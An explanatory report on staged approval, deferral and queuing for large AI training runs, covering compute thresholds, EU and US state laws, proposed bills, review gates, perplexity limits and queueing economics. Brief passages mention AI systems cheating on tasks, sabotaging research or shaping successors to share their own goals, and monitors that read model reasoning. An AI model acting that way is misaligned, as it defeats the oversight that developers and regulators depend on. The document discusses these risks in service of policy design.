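# Staged approval and queuing for large AI training runs

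## Delay instead of refusal, and what is being rationed

Staged approval and queuing regulate large projects by controlling when they may go ahead. An authority that uses them rarely rejects a project. Instead, it makes the developer wait until someone can review the application, or it approves the project in stages and asks for new evidence at each one. Medicines regulators and electricity grid operators already work this way, and some legislators and researchers want something similar for the largest AI training runs.

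### What a training run is

A training run is the continuous computation that produces an AI model or substantially improves one. According to Smith's *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024), the model begins as a structure of random numbers with no abilities. It acquires them by processing masses of data on thousands of specialised chips. Pre-training is the first stage and usually the largest. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define it as the foundational run, on a large amount of data, that builds the model's general capabilities; smaller experimental runs may come before it. Reinforcement learning often follows. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and the training procedure strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. The developer's staff may then use the model internally. Release comes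 last, through a website or a programming interface, or by publishing the model's files for anyone to download.

A regulator who looks only at release will miss some of the danger. In Smith's example, a foreign government steals the model during training because the data centre has poor security.

The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, each a single arithmetic operation on two numbers. A common rule of thumb for estimating the total is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. A model with one billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10²² FLOP, close to the 10²³ that the Commission treats as typical for a model of that size.

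Chips offer another way to count. Assume, for round numbers, a chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. The totals that lawmakers have picked as thresholds, meaning levels above which a rule applies, then work out like this:

| Total compute | Where the law uses it | Chip-hours | Time on 10,000 chips | Rental bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | EU: general-purpose model | 69,000 | 7 hours | $139,000 |
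| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU: presumed systemic risk | 6.9 million | 29 days | $13.9 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California, New York | 69 million | 289 days | $139 million |

With 100,000 chips, the run in the last row would take about a month. If each chip drew 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, the site would need 150 megawatts throughout the run. These figures are calculated from assumed prices and speeds, not taken from any company's accounts. Newer chips are faster, and the cost estimates leave out failed experiments, data, salaries and the building. The middle row no longer describes just a few exceptional projects. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months.

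A developer that rents 100,000 chips for a month-long training run, but must first leave them idle for a month while officials deliberate, pays as much for the waiting as for the training. Most developers would find other work for the chips in the meantime, which would reduce the loss but rarely eliminate it.

### What counts as a deferral

A deferral postpones a project without refusing it. An official can defer a project by signing an order or by leaving the application undecided. A developer whose project is refused knows the outcome and can appeal, redesign the project or spend the money elsewhere. After a deferral, the application is still pending, and the same project may yet go ahead unchanged.

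Under a fixed cap, such as a rule that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, a developer gains nothing by waiting and has to make the project smaller. A moratorium halts a whole class of projects, careful and reckless alike, until some date or event. One American campaign group, Irreplaceable, wants all frontier development (work on the most advanced models) to stop so that Congress has time to legislate, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Under a law that requires only notification, the developer tells the authority about the project and continues without waiting for approval.

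The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. One bill described in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists, so the length of the pause would depend on how fast Congress and the White House can set one up.

Most importantly, a long enough deferral can have the same effect as a refusal. Suppose the $139 million run from the table would produce a model that earns $300 million if training began today. Rivals keep improving, so each month of waiting takes 6% off what the model would earn (the project's decay rate). After twelve months it would earn about $143 million, slightly more than the run costs. After thirteen months it would earn about $134 million, and training would no longer be worthwhile. If the authority approves the project in month fourteen, the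 developer will have no financial reason to start. Because the authority never issued a refusal, the developer may have had nothing to appeal against, unless the law also set a review clock, a time limit within which officials must decide.

### Three different shortages

There is reason to make AI training runs wait only if something is in short supply. That could be the attention of qualified reviewers, the compute (or the electricity behind it), or permission to advance beyond a given level of capability. People who argue about licensing tend to conflate these, but each produces a different kind of wait.

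A queue can ration reviewers' time. Smith observed in 2024 that expertise in machine learning sat mostly in companies and universities, and that the US federal government lacked it. If applications arrive faster than a small staff can decide them, a queue forms. A developer's wait then depends largely on who else has applied and hardly at all on how dangerous its own project is, so a simple, sound proposal can spend months behind a complicated, bad one. Officials can fix this administratively by hiring more people, shortening the forms, or raising the threshold so that fewer projects need a review. If the threshold stays fixed while training runs grow, more projects need a review and the queue gets longer. If officials had to review every model above 10²⁵ FLOP before training, all of Bertuzzi's tens of models would be in the queue.

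When compute is scarce, developers may have to wait even if officials approve every application immediately, because the chips or power they need are unavailable. The wait ends when somebody builds more capacity, or when a project ahead of them in the queue finishes or drops out. This scarcity usually comes from the market, but a government could also use it deliberately. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a Biden-era legal memo from the Institute for Law & AI, discusses whether a US president could use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to allocate scarce chips to companies that meet licensing conditions. This may be possible in theory, but the memo describes it as unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely, and notes that no president has used the Act's allocation power since the end of the Cold War.

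Permission to advance differs from the other things being rationed because an authority creates the shortage itself. It withholds permission because it does not yet have good evidence that models at the next level (able, for instance, to break into secured computer systems unaided) will be safe to build or use. Hiring more clerks does little to shorten this wait, and adding chips does even less. The wait ends, possibly for every developer at once, only when somebody produces convincing evidence, which may never happen. Smith called the science of AI evaluation "very much in its infancy" and pointed out that leading developers were still discovering new abilities in their models after release. That was nearly three years ago, but the difficulty remains. In AP's December 2026 report, Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute says that oversight gets harder as the models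 become more powerful.

Companies could also delay training runs themselves, without a government withholding permission. The Institute for Law & AI raises the possibility that they could agree on how quickly to increase the size of training runs, with presidential approval and some protection from antitrust suits. This would be pacing, which means deliberately delaying the date when AI systems of a given capability are developed.

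Delays caused by a shortage of evidence need a different remedy from delays caused by a shortage of staff. If evidence is lacking, processing applications faster only produces permits that nobody can justify. But when the office is short of staff, nobody learns anything about the model during the months in the queue, and a developer is right to complain that the delay has not improved safety.

### What the law requires in December 2026

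The European Union comes closest to identifying a training run before it starts. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries "systemic risk". This threshold is a proxy for the legal test, which is whether the model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission does not regard that level of capability as fixed. The European Commission's *Article 52*, the official text as of 27 July 2026, requires the provider to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or it becomes known that it will.

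A developer can know very early that a model will cross the compute threshold. Developers plan large runs and set aside the chips well in advance, so under the Commission's non-binding guidelines they should estimate the total compute before pre-training begins and notify the Commission then if the estimate exceeds the threshold. The notice has to give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. If the estimate falls short, the developer should keep counting. Later training adds to the same total and can carry a model over the threshold long after pre-training has finished, so an approval check only at the start of pre-training would miss such a model.

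Article 52 contains no approval step and no standstill period, so a developer could send its notice on a Monday and start the run on the Tuesday. It may argue, with the notice, that its model should not carry the systemic-risk label, and the Commission may accept or reject the argument, but the decision affects the label and the duties attached to it, not whether the run can proceed. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, those duties require the provider to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from attack, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission can fine providers that fail to comply. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The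 European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August.

American law on the subject comes mainly from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European figure. The count includes the original run and later modifications, such as reinforcement learning (Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The law's stated aim is more transparency (California Legislature, *California SB 53*, 2025), and the duties fit that aim.

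New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same two thresholds. It covers anyone who has started training a model and has used, or intends to use, that much computing power, so a developer can come under the law before the run is finished. But according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the model report is due before or at deployment, not before training. Large developers must also register with the state and regularly send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, so models that are never released still face some oversight. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* puts the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is little for a company with $500 million in revenue.

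Illinois has a similar law starting in 2027. Its distinctive feature is an annual independent audit, which begins in 2028 according to the lawyer Tam in *United States*. The audit checks whether a company has complied, without delaying its training runs.

There is no general federal licence for large training runs. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI framework when Morrison Foerster published *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* in September 2026, and AP reported on 4 December that the various bills were still circulating without agreement on their core ideas. The accord that President Trump signed with the heads of the largest AI companies in September is voluntary. An earlier executive order, no longer in force, required companies to report on large models they were developing or planned to develop, but the Institute for Law & AI concluded even then that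 a full licensing regime would almost certainly need new legislation. One bill to create such a regime, described in Wilkins's *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (2026), has not left committee.

None of the EU's rules for general-purpose models, US federal law, or the laws of California, New York and Illinois require a developer to get a regulator's approval of a model before training starts. This conclusion does not extend to China, South Korea, the United Kingdom or other countries, which have their own rules. Developers in the EU and the United States may also need building permits and a grid connection for a new data centre, and waiting for these can delay a training run for years, even if nobody has reviewed the model.

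Evidence about how deferral would work therefore has to come mostly from other industries and from cases in which AI companies have held back their own models. The question is whether waiting changes which projects proceed or only when they proceed. Suppose two developers apply on the same day, one rich and able to wait, the other dependent on loans, and both receive permission a year later. If both then train the models they had planned, the authority has only delayed them. But if the second developer has gone bankrupt by then, the authority has in effect chosen between them, even though no official compared the two or considered which was safer.

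## How staged authorisation of a training run would work

Under staged authorisation, a project must stop at set points and get permission to continue. Legislators, campaigners and senior figures at two AI companies have proposed most parts of such a scheme for AI training. This section follows one application from start to finish to show how the parts would fit together.

Suppose a developer with 100,000 chips wants to train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier, the run would take 87 days and cost $417 million. The scheme in this table is invented, with time limits chosen only to illustrate the arithmetic.

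| Gate | What the developer submits | Who decides | Review clock | If nobody decides in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Compute estimate, risk assessment, security and shutdown plans | Licensing agency | 60 days from a complete application | Refusal, with a right of appeal |
| Checkpoints during training | Test results from a saved copy of the model, incident reports | Evaluators stationed at the company | 5 days, while training continues | Training continues |
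| Before internal use | Tests of the finished model, intended uses, monitoring plan | Licensing agency | 30 days | Small monitored trial only |
| Before release | Full evaluation, evidence that the safeguards work | Licensing agency | 90 days | Refusal, with a right of appeal |

### Before training

When the developer first applies, there is no model to test, so the application consists of forecasts: how much compute the run will use, what smaller models built by the same method could do, how the data centre will prevent theft, and how staff would shut the system down. The campaign group ControlAI wants a training licence of this kind for every run above 10²⁵ FLOP. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would require applicants to submit detailed plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting down systems that turn out to be unacceptably dangerous. A commission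 drawn from both parties would run the regulator. Data centres operating above 10¹⁷ operations a second would need a separate compute licence, which at the chip speed assumed here would cover anyone with about 250 chips. Companies building products on a licensed model would need an application licence. ControlAI hopes industry fees will help the regulator decide promptly, but it proposes no time limit.

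Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, would require less at this stage. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines five principles for legislation. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, quotes the details in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Each time a company starts training a new frontier model, it would have to assess security, monitoring and alignment (whether the model pursues the goals its makers intend). The government could block a run that presented an unacceptable risk, using a well-defined administrative process. As Amodei describes it, the company would not need approval first, so training would presumably go ahead if officials did nothing.

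Where a law does require approval, the wait for a decision depends largely on when the review clock starts and what stops it. Suppose the agency in the table spends 20 days checking that the application is complete before starting its 60-day review. Halfway through the review, it asks for another set of test results and stops the clock for the 25 days the developer needs to produce them. The approval arrives on day 105, although the agency has met its 60-day limit. A legislator who wanted the 60-day limit to hold in practice would also have to limit the completeness check and allow the agency to stop the clock only once.

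The law also needs a default rule for when the agency misses a deadline. If silence counts as approval, an understaffed agency will let through applications that nobody has read, and officials facing a deadline may ask for more documents just to pause it. If silence counts as refusal, the developer at least has a decision to appeal, whereas with no rule the application stays pending. Approval by default makes sense for routine cases, and ControlAI proposes something close to it, in which a new application licence would be approved automatically if it was substantially similar to an existing one and the model had no significant new capabilities. The largest training runs have no such precedent, so silence counts as refusal for them in the table.

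### Checkpoints and internal use

During a run, the developer regularly saves copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints. It can pause the run at a checkpoint and resume later without losing work, but leaving 100,000 chips idle costs $4.8 million a day, so a 30-day review would cost $144 million. Reviews during a run therefore have to be quick, which is a good reason to put the reviewers inside the company.

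Amodei had already called for embedded evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). These would be outsiders with roughly an employee's access, who would examine the training process as well as finished models. He compares them to the supervisors that some banking regulators place in banks. In the table, they have five days to object while the run continues, which is about 6% of the run. If they find something alarming on the fifth day, the model will be slightly more capable than the one they tested, and the developer may have to go back to the earlier copy.

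The checkpoints could fall at fixed amounts of compute, say every 10²⁶ FLOP. A checkpoint at the start of reinforcement learning would also be sensible, because the model then starts learning to carry out tasks, and earlier tests may no longer be a good guide to how it behaves.

Once training has finished, the company's staff can use the model, including to help design the next one. An approval step at release would come too late to affect this. Amodei would therefore require a new risk assessment when internal use begins, and the government could block that use as well.

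Some evidence suggests that approval at this gate should be gradual. OpenAI describes an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, that showed unwanted behaviour the company's existing tests had missed. Staff noticed it through limited, monitored use. They paused access, wrote new tests based on what they had seen, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access under continued monitoring. An agency that banned all internal use until the tests were complete would have prevented the use that revealed the gaps in them, while one that approved unrestricted use would have relied on tests that missed the behaviour. A small monitored trial avoids both mistakes, though it exposes the company's own systems to whatever the model does.

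### Before release

American legislators have worked out the release gate in more detail than the other gates. In December 2024 five senators led by Mitt Romney introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S.5616), which lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Before deploying one, a developer would have had to run an evaluation designed by a new office in the Commerce Department and submit the results with a written notice. The evaluation would have covered only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks.

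The office could then open a review. It had to finish within 90 days of accepting the notice and report the result within five more days. If it prohibited the model, it had to explain why. The developer could ask for a second review, which had another 90-day limit and priority over other cases, or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who also had 90 days. A developer that went through all three stages in turn could wait 280 days, plus the time it spent preparing its own papers.

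The bill sets no deadline for accepting a notice and has no rule on whether a request for more material stops the 90-day count. More importantly, it does not expressly forbid a developer to deploy a model during the review. The ban, backed by up to ten years in prison, covers only models that the office has already prohibited. On a plain reading, a developer may therefore deploy a model unless the office has prohibited it, although the Secretary could issue regulations on timing that might close this gap.

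S.5616 also defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. Developers would have had to follow security and testing standards during training and report on them, but they could have trained the model and used it internally without approval.

S.2938, introduced in the Congress now ending, has the same compute threshold but looser conditions for deployment. According to the section-by-section summary on the bill-tracking site Congress Docket, nobody could deploy a covered model without taking part in an Energy Department testing programme and handing over whatever the department requested, which could include the training data and the model's parameters. Fines would start at $1 million a day. The summary mentions neither a pass mark nor a time limit. As described, the bill requires only cooperation, so a developer could apparently release a model that had done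 badly in the tests. Within 360 days the department would also have to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress, covering licensing among other things.

### What the Sanders-Casar permit would cover

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is much stricter. It would ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and pause all advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set rules and a process for reviewing models. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

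Press accounts differ on what happens after the pause. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), published the day the sponsors unveiled the bill, reports that companies would submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison* reports that they would need federal permission before training, and that the head of the new department would set a "rolling threshold" for which models count as advanced. Wilkins also describes a requirement for permission to train.

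Some early confusion was inevitable because Sanders announced the bill before publishing it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported on 3 September that the full text was not yet out. That does not explain why accounts still differed later, and the sponsors' own summary refers only to reviews that ensure safe "development and deployment". Both versions could be right if the department can reject a plan before training begins, and Roll Call's phrase "final approval" suggests there is an earlier approval. If the department merely receives the plan, the developer in the example could spend its $417 million on training and learn only afterwards whether it may sell the result.

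### Time, evidence or a moving line

The authority can approve the next stage because enough time has passed, because the developer has produced evidence, or because the authority has changed the limit that the model must not exceed. Suppose a model finishes training on 1 January 2027 and is much more capable than its predecessors.

Amodei suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for such a model, during which it could do other work but nobody may use it to improve future frontier models. Developers could start to use it for this on 2 March after a 60-day wait, or on 1 April after a 90-day wait. The purpose is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors, one after another, without human intervention or understanding. The wait can end without anyone judging whether the model is safe. But a qualified agency could extend it substantially, and Amodei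 suggests no maximum, so the wait could become indefinite.

The AI Futures Project likes the idea and wants a longer wait. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians from the group's forecasting model, with wide uncertainty. The estimates also assume that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which he calls generous. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer that improves its models in small steps might never trigger the wait.

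*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) had earlier proposed that companies automate AI research only with models that finished training some months ago, perhaps nine. Under that rule, the model in the example would become available for research on 1 October. Because every model has the same long waiting period, the cutoff for the industry moves forward by a day each day without any official having to update it. Under S.5616, by comparison, the Commerce Secretary would have recommended changes to the bill's definition at least every two years, and Congress would then have had to act on them.

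An age limit also adjusts to the speed of progress. A nine-month limit keeps some very capable systems out of research when models improve quickly, but hinders research little when progress stalls. Lifland and colleagues hope it would also postpone the point at which an AI system could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its own goals. However, age does not measure safety, so a model with a dangerous flaw qualifies after nine months even if nobody has found the flaw.

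Holding a model until there is evidence is meant to solve that problem. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in September that further scaling should depend on whether developers can demonstrate that more capable systems remain safe and under human control. Such a demonstration usually takes the form of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer would finish pre-training, then hold off on reinforcement learning until it could show, for instance, that its monitoring would catch the model cheating on the tasks. The wait might last anywhere from a week to years, depending on how good the developer's evidence was.

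Under Amodei's last principle, pacing, the government would similarly block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland objects to relying on this now because he doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He would still rather the government had the power to block models than leave companies to judge their own risks. In the long run, Lifland and colleagues regard a version of pacing as the ideal, with independent assessors estimating each company's risk and the government enforcing a ceiling, such as less than 1% existential risk a month. An estimate that precise currently seems hard to defend to a company with billions of dollars at stake.

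### Pachocki's perplexity limits

In November Pachocki suggested a number that could define such thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester takes a passage that the model has not seen and checks, at every token, what probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Averaging the negative logarithms of those probabilities gives the log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss:

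L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N), and perplexity = e^L

If the model assigns probabilities of 50%, 25% and 50% to the correct tokens in a three-token passage, L is about 0.92 and the perplexity is about 2.5. This is roughly the uncertainty of a choice between 2.5 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have L = 0.

According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Below 0.8, the company's models developed what Pachocki calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. He wants the industry to agree on a first limit and on what developers must achieve before anyone passes it. His example, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. A series of further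 limits would follow.

OpenAI's chief scientist has not proposed a figure for the first limit or a starting date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. The range of 0.68 to 0.70 in coverage of the essay is an extrapolation of where new abilities might emerge, and Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) states that it is not the suggested limit.

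One advantage of perplexity over FLOP as a trigger is that it reflects more efficient training methods. These methods produce a better model from the same compute, which lowers perplexity but doesn't change the FLOP count. Developers can also measure perplexity on saved copies of the model during pre-training, so a perplexity limit could halt a run at a checkpoint.

However, it measures only part of what makes a model capable. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's score changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, even though the models had improved enormously through reinforcement learning and other work after pre-training. A perplexity gate would have missed nearly all of that improvement. Mint's *Explained* lists this among four weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledges. Another is that nobody knows the lowest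 achievable score, which depends on how unpredictable text is. As models approach that floor, smaller gains in the score will correspond to larger jumps in ability.

Scores are even harder to compare between companies, because OpenAI's figures come from a fixed sample of its own internal code, which its rivals cannot use, and other developers divide text into tokens differently. Microsoft's AI chief says that the companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. A common test set, kept secret by an outside body and scored per character instead of per token, would remove much of this difficulty, but it would still be no basis for setting the limit. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score, so any limit chosen today would be a guess about danger.

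### What 60 days of waiting cost

Suppose the developer's chips are already installed when the 60-day review before training begins. At $2 per chip-hour, the cost of leaving them idle is:

100,000 chips × 24 hours × 60 days × $2 = $288 million

That is 69% of the price of the training run. Most developers would lose less, because they could use the chips to serve customers, run small experiments or test existing models. Lifland and colleagues' simplest plan for a temporary pause relies on this, since it would let companies keep all their chips running provided that they used them to serve customers. If 80,000 of the chips each earned $1.50 an hour, they would bring in $173 million during the wait and reduce the loss to $115 million. A company that was already turning customers away for lack of capacity might lose very little.

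The substitute work pays less if the authority holds up several developers at once, since they will all be offering spare chips. It also pays less if nobody knows when the wait will end. With a fixed 60-day wait, the developer can sign a two-month contract. Under an open-ended hold, it has to take short jobs at poor rates, or commit the chips for longer and risk having none free when permission arrives.

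A developer that applies before its chips are delivered may avoid the idle cost, but it will still lose money by reaching the market later. At the 6% monthly decay rate used earlier, a model that would have earned $900 million earns about $105 million less after a two-month delay, even if the chips were never idle. These lost earnings are usually the main cost of delay at the gates after training, because the chips are by then in use for other work.

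### Freedman v. Maryland and the right to a prompt decision

American developers could also go to court over a long wait. If code or AI models count as speech, a rule against training or releasing a model without a licence may be a prior restraint, which is a restriction on expression before it takes place. In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that required cinemas to submit films to a censorship board, because the procedure lacked adequate safeguards against delay. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) draws four requirements for licensing schemes from this and related cases: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to judicial review, and a burden on the government to justify refusal.

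Open-ended holds do badly on that list. They have no decision date, and a safety case puts the burden on the developer to show that its model is safe. S.5616 does better because it sets a 90-day limit and requires an explanation for a prohibition, although appeals under it go to the Commerce Secretary rather than a judge.

The Freedman rule may not apply, however. Mark and Scher doubt that the First Amendment protects a model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine its output. In Bernstein v. Department of State, a 1990s case about an encryption program, the Ninth Circuit distinguished code that programmers write and read from object code, which only instructs a machine. Weights resemble object code, since nobody uses them to communicate ideas to another person. Courts would probably give some protection to the algorithms used in training, though, because people write and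 discuss them. Bernstein does not bind other courts, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech.

Even if models are speech, a licensing scheme does not need the Freedman safeguards when it is content-neutral, meaning that it regulates the time, place or manner of expression regardless of the message. Mark and Scher cite Thomas v. Chicago Park District (2002), a case about permits for events in a public park. A gate that depends on compute looks content-neutral, because a threshold of 10²⁶ operations applies whatever the model goes on to write. That argument is harder to make for a release test that checks whether a model will give instructions for a biological weapon, because the tester judges the content of the text. A court might then apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling government interest and a narrowly tailored rule.

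Mark and Scher think that a well-drafted scheme could survive even this. They cite Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups in peaceful ways to resolve conflict, without proof that the groups were planning an imminent attack on the United States. Help with biological weapons is a fairly close analogy. They concede that some courts may find the risk of losing control of an AI system too abstract.

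They advise legislators to assume strong protection for AI models and draft accordingly. Staged authorisation would then need a firm deadline and a route to court at every gate. An official who still lacked good evidence at the deadline would have to either approve the model or defend a refusal before a judge.

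## How an approval queue behaves, and other ways to decide who goes first

A legal deadline does not add reviewers, so an overloaded agency will either miss it or rush the review. Even an agency with enough staff for an average year will have a queue for much of that year, because applications do not arrive evenly.

### Why a queue forms

Suppose the licensing agency has one team of reviewers, which takes a month on average to review an application and so can decide 12 a year. Developers file nine a year. If one application arrived every 40 days and each review took exactly 30 days, nobody would wait. But two developers may file in the same week, and then one has to wait for the other's review to finish. The team cannot get ahead during a quiet month, because it has nothing to review until somebody files.

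Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, links the length of a queue to the time people spend in it:

L = λW

Little's law is L = λW, where L is the average number of applications pending, including the one under review, λ (lambda) is the average number that arrive in a year, and W is the average time, in years, from filing to decision. If nine arrive each year and each takes a third of a year, three are pending on average. The law holds for almost any queue that is not growing without limit, whatever order officials work in. If an agency publishes how many applications it receives and how many are pending, readers can therefore calculate its average wait.

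Predicting the wait takes a further model. The simplest has a single server, in this case the review team. It assumes that applications arrive at random and that review times vary a great deal, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. Then:

W = 1/(μ − λ)

μ (mu) is the number of applications the team could decide in a year if it always had one to work on. The formula applies only if μ is larger than λ.

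| Applications a year (λ) | Decisions possible a year (μ) | Average time from filing to decision | Average number pending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 12 | 4 months | 3 |
| 11 | 12 | 12 months | 11 |
| 15 | 12 | Keeps rising | Grows by 3 a year |

If a team can decide 12 applications a year, an increase from nine applications a year to 11 triples the wait, even though the team could in theory still decide all of them. At 15 a year, the backlog reaches 12 after four years, so the team has a year's work to finish before it gets to a new application.

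The same sensitivity means that a little extra capacity can greatly shorten a queue near its limit. With 11 applications a year, a team that decided 13 instead of 12 would halve the average time to a decision, to six months. More predictable reviews would help almost as much. If every review took exactly a month, the average time at 11 applications a year would fall from 12 months to six and a half, because no single difficult case could hold up everyone behind it. An agency could get part of this benefit by giving the most unusual applications to a separate team.

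### When only five companies apply

The formula assumes many applicants who act independently and keep filing at the same rate however long the queue gets. Only a few companies train the largest models, and they watch the queue and one another.

If five developers make all the applications, and each would file again about four months after its last decision, they would file 15 a year if decisions were instant. According to the formula, that rate produces an endless backlog. But each developer might have only one application pending at a time, perhaps because it cannot plan its next model until it knows whether it can train this one. The queue then never exceeds five. A version of the model for a small, fixed group of applicants gives an average of 2.2 months from filing to decision, with the agency deciding 9.6 applications a year. The other five or so are never filed. The published waiting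 time would look healthy even though the approval process had cut the number of projects by about a third.

Applications from a small group may also arrive together, for example if all five developers plan their next run around the same new generation of chips. If they file in the same week, the last will wait about five months, even if the reviewers had been idle all year. A rule's start date can also bunch applications together. In November the US Commerce Department began to require licences to supply chips to foreign data centres that rent Chinese companies more computing power than about 760 Nvidia H100s provide. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, existing providers must obtain their licences within 90 days, and the department expects about a hundred more applications a year. These licences cover chip supply rather than training runs, but the department's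 reviewers could easily face their largest pile of applications when they have the least experience.

At 11 applications a year, a queue that starts empty also needs many years to approach its long-run average of 12 months. By then, both the models and the threshold will probably have changed.

### Why too many people join

Pinhas Naor's *The Regulation of Queue Size by Levying Tolls* (1969) models customers who can see the length of a queue before they decide whether to join. Each customer joins if the service is worth at least as much to them as the expected wait costs. Naor showed that these customers join more often than is best for the group, because each ignores the delay they impose on people who arrive later.

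For example, suppose approval is worth $60 million to a developer, each month of waiting costs it $10 million, and reviews take a month on average. A developer that finds four applications ahead of it expects to wait five months, including its own review, at a cost of $50 million. It joins because it expects to gain $10 million. But its application adds about a month to the wait of every developer that arrives before the queue next empties, costing each of them about $10 million.

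With nine potential applications a year, if the developers stopped joining the queue once three applications were pending, their combined gain after waiting costs would be highest, at about $319 million a year. If each follows its own interest, they keep joining until six are pending, and the combined gain falls to about $282 million. Naor's remedy is a toll, which in this example could be a $25 million application fee. The third developer in the queue would still gain $5 million after paying it, but the fourth would lose $5 million by joining and so would stay away.

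This calculation leaves out any harm the models might do to the public, so it cannot be used to decide how many runs a government should allow. It also assumes that customers don't care how long others wait. A developer with several applications pending would bear some of the delay it causes, so it should be more restrained. But a developer that competes with the company behind it in the queue may be glad to delay it, and a fee that reflects only congestion would then be too low.

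### Pre-emptive filing

If the wait is 12 months, a developer has to apply that long before it wants to train. It may not yet know which of two designs will work, or how many chips its supplier will deliver, so it applies for both designs and plans to drop one later. This is pre-emptive filing, which means a developer applies early, or for more than it needs, to hold a place in line or keep a rival out. Each spare application lengthens the queue, which gives every developer more reason to file spares.

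Spare applications filed because of long waits can make the waits longer. Suppose developers have nine real projects a year and the agency can decide 12 applications. Developers also file two spare applications a year for every year they expect to wait, and the agency reviews them all. The queue can settle at a six-month wait, with developers filing one spare a year, because the formula gives six months for ten applications a year. Without spares, the wait would be four months.

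That balance is fragile. If several reviewers resign and the wait climbs past 12 months, developers will file spare applications fast enough to keep lengthening it, even after the agency replaces those reviewers. If developers filed three spares for each year of waiting instead of two, the wait would never settle, leaving the agency with a permanent backlog even though it had more than enough staff for the real projects.

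The agency could charge a deposit that grows with time, limit each developer to one or two pending applications, or forbid developers to sell their places. Each has drawbacks. A $1 million deposit means little to a company planning a $417 million run but may deter a university. A limit on applications works only if officials can tell when two applicants have the same owner. Electricity grid operators have faced speculative filing on a much larger scale.

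### Choosing the order

Officials also have to decide which application to open next, and a 90-day limit does not settle that. S.5616 gave priority to second reviews, which would have favoured companies the office had already turned down over those it had not yet looked at.

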